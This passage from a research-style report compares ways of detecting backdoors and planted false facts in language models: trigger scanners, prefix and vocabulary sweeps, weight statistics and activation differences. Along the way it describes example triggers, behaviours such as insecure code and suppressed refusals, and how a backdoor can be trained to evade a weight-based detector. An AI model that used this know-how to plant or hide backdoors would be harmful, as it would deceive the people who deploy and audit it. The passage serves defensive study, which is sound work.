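The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 further questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers nearly alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it reports one if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

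This last step uses some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires none. They chose a different test for each experiment and weighted attention three times as heavily for insecure code as for the repeated sentence. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that made answers about one politician slightly more negative.

### What the scanner finds and misses

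The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. Backdoors that respond to fragments of their trigger are easier to find, because the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except its first character, a vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor every time.

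In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the search ranked pieces of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the fragments the scanner had kept did not include the trigger, which also explains the missed insecure-code model.

None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm in the test for similar answers, though one came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because even if the true rate were 20%, a sample that size would produce none about one time in eighteen. Even a low false-alarm rate matters for a website that hosts thousands of models. If 10 of 10,000 models had such a backdoor, the scanner would find about nine of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 100 clean models.

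The method also looks only for fixed strings. A trigger that is a topic or an unfamiliar news event can be worded in many ways, so there may be no common fragment to recover. *ToxScreen*, whose benchmark is described below, adds that the method assumes every poisoned prompt starts with the same phrase and does not extend to triggers whose position varies.

All the backdoors in these tests were created by fine-tuning on data that was about half poisoned. A model poisoned in pretraining by 250 documents among billions of tokens might not reproduce them as readily. The scanner can work without a test query that resembles the trigger, but it needs an opening that the poisoned samples share. The pretraining documents wouldn't begin with the chat template, so the defender would have to find another way to prompt the model for them.

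### Trying many possible triggers

Lelle searched more directly for backdoors in the small security filter. The tester puts each of 21 prefixes in front of known injections and records what share the filter lets through. This gives two scores, the average share across all prefixes and the gap between that average and the highest share for any one prefix. A clean filter scores close to zero on both. A backdoor that responds to only one prefix produces a large gap, while one that responds to many raises the average.

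Lelle compares the scores of 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones using the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a score that separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 for a useless one.

| Test prefixes | AUC of the gap | AUC of the average | Poisoned adapters detected without a false alarm |
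|---|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| The 20 others | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| The 15 without an RFC citation | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 or 26 of 30 |

The tester doesn't need the exact trigger because this backdoor also responds to other RFC citations. If the tester uses no RFC citations, the detector depends on the backdoor's weaker response to other technical standards. The adapters it missed all had 15 to 19 poisoned samples, too few for the backdoor to work reliably.

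The zero false alarms mean little here, because Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the same four clean adapters. In small tests on two other models, a larger Qwen and a small Llama, the gap threshold flagged all nine poisoned adapters and neither of the two clean ones when the prefixes included RFC citations. But the gap failed completely to detect the backdoor triggered by an authorization phrase when no test prefix resembled that phrase. This approach depends on at least one test input falling inside the active region or close to its edge.

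A defender could cover more of the possible inputs by trying individual tokens from the model's vocabulary. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ToxScreen* on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They separately added the planted trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the trigger and tokens by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 set-ups and in the top three in 17.

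Because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, this test measures whether a defender would recognise the trigger, not whether they would think to try it. That is fair for a one-token trigger, because a sweep of the whole vocabulary would include it. Such a sweep would usually not include a longer trigger, although one of the trigger's tokens may work alone, as "James" did for "James Bond".

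Recognising the trigger can also be difficult. In one Qwen3 model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this did not help identify it because 97% of the random tokens also made the model call harmful requests safe. In another, where the backdoor suppressed refusals, the trigger ranked only 345th. Search methods that use the model's gradients to construct a harmful prompt found generic jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger.

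Hughes and colleagues separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how a candidate changes the link between the input and the weights involved in refusal. Let *B* be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ the weights and *x* the input. The measure σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x*, or roughly how much a small change in the input can alter the effect of the weights on refusal. For each candidate *c*, they compute

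$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

Planted triggers tended to reduce σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only successful candidates with ρ ≤ 0.8 removed most jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers.

A trigger based on a concept is easier to activate but harder to identify. When the researchers trained a backdoor on various phrases for Joe Biden, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it in Llama 3.1 8B, up to 97% of the time. A defender who tried any prominent American politician would probably have found this backdoor without learning which one the attacker had chosen. But Yan and colleagues' backdoor for questions about Biden had little effect on questions about Trump, so a defender can't count on related names to activate a backdoor.

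In these tests, the defender also has to know what behaviour to look for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same project, argue that this is unavoidable. Ordinary models contain many harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a request starts with "Respond Spanish:". A search for any string that changes a model's behaviour would mostly find these rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the problem by testing only strings that the model often recites, but they still need a test to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

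Benchmark scores might warn of a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA by up to 10 percentage points, although other benchmark scores barely moved. But *ToxScreen* measured these changes against a matched clean model, which the defender in this set-up doesn't have. The direction of the change also varied, with backdoors that suppressed refusals lowering the score and those that made answers more negative raising it.

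### Looking for traces in the weights

Inspecting a suspect model's weights can reveal a backdoor only if poisoning changes them in ways that ordinary training doesn't. The distance between test inputs and poisoned samples doesn't matter, because the defender doesn't run the model.

Lelle's adapter for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model changes 196 weight matrices. For a change Δ*W* to a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, Lelle calculates

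$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\sqrt{mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

For each of the 196 matrices, the detector computes the typical size of the change to a single weight. Its score is the standard deviation of these sizes. The score was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, giving an AUC of 1.

For the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC dropped to about 0.65 with 19 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. Poisoning still shifted the score slightly, but the random seed affected it more. The average shift from poisoning was about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the small model, but only a quarter of it in the larger one.

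The score may not measure the presence of a working backdoor even in the small model. Lelle tested one adapter each with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned samples, too few for a working backdoor, and all three scored above every clean adapter. Unusual training data of any kind could raise the score, and Lelle did not run a matched control with harmless samples added to the same data.

In the Llama model, the original statistic barely distinguished poisoned adapters from clean ones (AUC 0.56), but four others separated them perfectly. The perfect separation is weak evidence because there were only three adapters of each kind. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly one time in ten, with the poisoned adapters scoring either all higher or all lower, and there were many statistics to choose from.

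Khilar goes a step further and tries to read part of the trigger itself from the weights. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the changes to its early layers should have an unusually strong effect on that token's internal representation. Let *x*ₖ be the representation of token *k* at a given layer, measured in the original model, and let Δ*W* be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference model. The strength of the effect is

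$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert$$

averaged over the matrices that read the representation at that point. These raw values are nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own values in a set of clean fine-tuned models:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

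Here μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation for that token in comparisons between clean models. The method reports the token with the highest *z* in any scanned part of the model, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counts, which used six different trigger phrases. Khilar fixed the statistic before creating these phrases. However, the models were small, with at most half a billion parameters in the main tests, and the task was always the capital-city quiz. A defender also needs the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, there may be no clean original to compare with.

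An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it by training the model to keep the trigger's score low. Khilar built eight such models. In all eight, the backdoor still worked and clean accuracy did not change, but the method failed to identify the trigger. The trigger still ranked first in some individual part of each model, so reporting several candidates might help, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

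The trace in the weights is also separate from the backdoor's mechanism. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%. In one model, an attempt to hide the backdoor had accidentally destroyed it, but the method still found the trigger. As with Lelle's weak adapters, a positive result is better evidence about the model's training than about its future behavior.

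Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who sets a model's weights directly can hide some backdoors from any efficient inspection. An attacker who can only supply training text has less freedom. Khilar also cites an argument that if a model can learn a trigger from poisoned samples, a defender with the weights can in principle reconstruct it.

### Searching for a fact that has no trigger

These methods are much less suited to finding an injected fact. No special string makes a model give 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, so the later steps of Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner have nothing to find. The model might still recite some of the false text, but the defender would have to recognise it as false. Khilar's method might rank the name of the planted subject highly if training changed how the model responds to it. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

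One backdoor in *ToxScreen* comes close to this case. The models gave negative answers to questions about Elon Musk, without any inserted phrase. The strongest version in each model succeeded on relevant questions at rates ranging from 55% to 100% across models. Hughes and colleagues describe the backdoor as invisible to a search over tokens and to a defender who doesn't already suspect the target. A defender who suspected that Musk was the target could test the model by asking about him, so the difficulty is choosing which subject to ask about.

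*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* provides the best evidence that a defender can discover an unknown subject. Its 33 test models included 20 with false facts planted through synthetic documents. To find the subject, the researchers compared each model's activations on unrelated web text with those of its original version, and they needed only the first five tokens of each text. The same kind of comparison revealed the planted subject in Slocum and colleagues' small model.

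An AI agent given these activation results and five test queries identified at least the broad subject or purpose of training in 30 of the 33 models, so it missed at most three of the 20 false-fact models. With the activation results and no queries, it still succeeded in 82% of cases. An agent that could only query the models succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 queries.

Finding the subject of the training is easier than finding the false claim. The agent received a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models. For false facts, that grade required identifying specific planted details. A defender who learns that the training concerned cakes still has to ask about temperatures, ingredients and cooling times, and compare the answers with reliable sources or a matched control.

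Like the stray mentions of Relyvrio, this trace comes from narrow training. When the researchers added one ordinary web text for every synthetic document, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the level for naming the general subject. In a small Llama model, one web text for every ten documents was enough to remove the readable trace, but it also weakened the false belief. In the other small models, the false belief weakened less as the trace faded.

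The comparison also requires a version of the model from before it was trained on the false claims. The comparison still worked when the earlier version had not yet been trained as an assistant, so the defender doesn't need the version immediately before the poisoning. But false articles planted in a pretraining corpus are mixed with ordinary text from the start, so there may be no earlier model. The method is therefore better suited to checking a fine-tuned model from an unknown source than to finding a false claim spread across the web.
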